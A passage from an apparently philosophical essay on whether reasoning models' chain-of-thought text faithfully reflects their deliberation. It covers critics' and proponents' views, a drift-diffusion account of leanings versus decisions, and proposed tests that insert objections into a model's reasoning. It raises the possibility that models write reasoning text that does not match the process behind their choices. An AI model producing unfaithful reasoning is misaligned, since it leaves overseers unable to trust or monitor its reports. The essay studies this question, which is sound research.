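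The magazine connects this objection to the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that programmers would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then credit it with understanding. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. The term "thinking tokens" invites the same mistake, as does the name of the "deliberation" pathway in Anthony's network.

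Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. In May 2026, one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and he says the model reasons as a human would. He also dismisses an earlier paper in which Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. He attributes their results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

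The unit distance proof is good evidence that the model's process is powerful, but weaker evidence that the text reflects that process, particularly because OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the original chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful text. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 and found that at least one weakness persists in current models.

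A better reply to Kambhampati comes from the experiments that change the text. If the words are only cues for the model's recall, the choice of words should matter little. Yet incorrect reasoning ruined the driving model's navigation, and in Mendi and Bent's experiment, half of the original reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did. Kambhampati allows that related words may help more than unrelated ones, so he could answer that misleading words are bad cues.

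His comparison with muttering also fits some cases of deliberation. Someone who mutters until she remembers a name is not deliberating, but someone who mutters "not Tuesday, that's the dentist" while choosing a day for lunch probably is, because the meaning of her words rules out an option. To tell which of these a model resembles, researchers need to know whether its choice depends on the meaning of the text or only on its associations. They could test this, for example, by adding or removing a "not", which reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all the words in place.

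### Early leanings and what overturns them

Even if a model leans towards one option before it writes, it may not have decided. Jill may lean towards the soup as soon as she opens the menu and go on to deliberate about it, provided that news of an allergen could change her mind. Hobbes and Dewey held that deliberation starts from such inclinations.

The drift-diffusion model can make the difference between a leaning and a decision precise. Earlier, the marker started at zero, halfway between the bounds at +*a* and −*a*. A leaning towards option A moves its starting point to some value *z* above zero, and a decision for A puts it at +*a*. The chance of ending with A is:

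P(A) = (exp(−2*vz*/σ²) − exp(2*va*/σ²)) / (exp(−2*va*/σ²) − exp(2*va*/σ²))

With *a* = σ = 1 and *z* = 0.5, the marker starts halfway to the bound for A. The person then switches to B 3% of the time if the considerations favour A (*v* = 1), 25% if they favour neither option, and 64% if they favour B (*v* = −1). If the marker had started at the bound for A, she would never switch, whatever the considerations.

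A probe that read this starting point perfectly could predict her choices well even though she responds to reasons. Suppose the considerations favour her leaning in nine cases out of ten and oppose it in the other. The probe would be right 91% of the time, even though she would usually change her mind when she ought to. The agreement of more than 80% between early and late readings in the tool-calling experiment is therefore compatible with deliberation, but also with a model that never reconsiders and a probe that makes mistakes.

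So we need to know how often a leaning gives way and what makes it give way. The car-wash runs suggest how often, at least for one question. If every run with reasoning started with a leaning towards walking, the reasoning led to the correct answer in 9 of 105. That is a low rate, given that there is a decisive objection to walking. In at least one run, the text came close to stating the objection, but the recommendation didn't change. In the "Baby Shark" example, the text did state the obstacle and the model called the tool anyway, but an intervention was pushing it towards the tool throughout.

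A more direct test would adapt the one in which Richardson and colleagues dispute a solver's current answer. Researchers would first measure which option the model leans toward, then insert into its reasoning a good objection to that option, a bad objection, or an unrelated remark of the same length. If the model deliberates, good objections should change its choice much more often than the other insertions. Inserted text can change a choice, as it did with the driving model, but that text was false and the images contradicted it. The grading experiments suggest that models may have trouble telling good objections from bad ones, particularly when they already have an answer.

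Passing this test would distinguish a leaning from a fixed decision without assuming that the text is a faithful report, but it would not show that the model meets Boghossian's taking condition.

The test also requires many runs. A person can deliberate without changing her mind, for example by considering an objection and finding it weak. A model's text may likewise end with the choice it began with, and a reader cannot tell from that text alone whether a better objection would have changed the choice.
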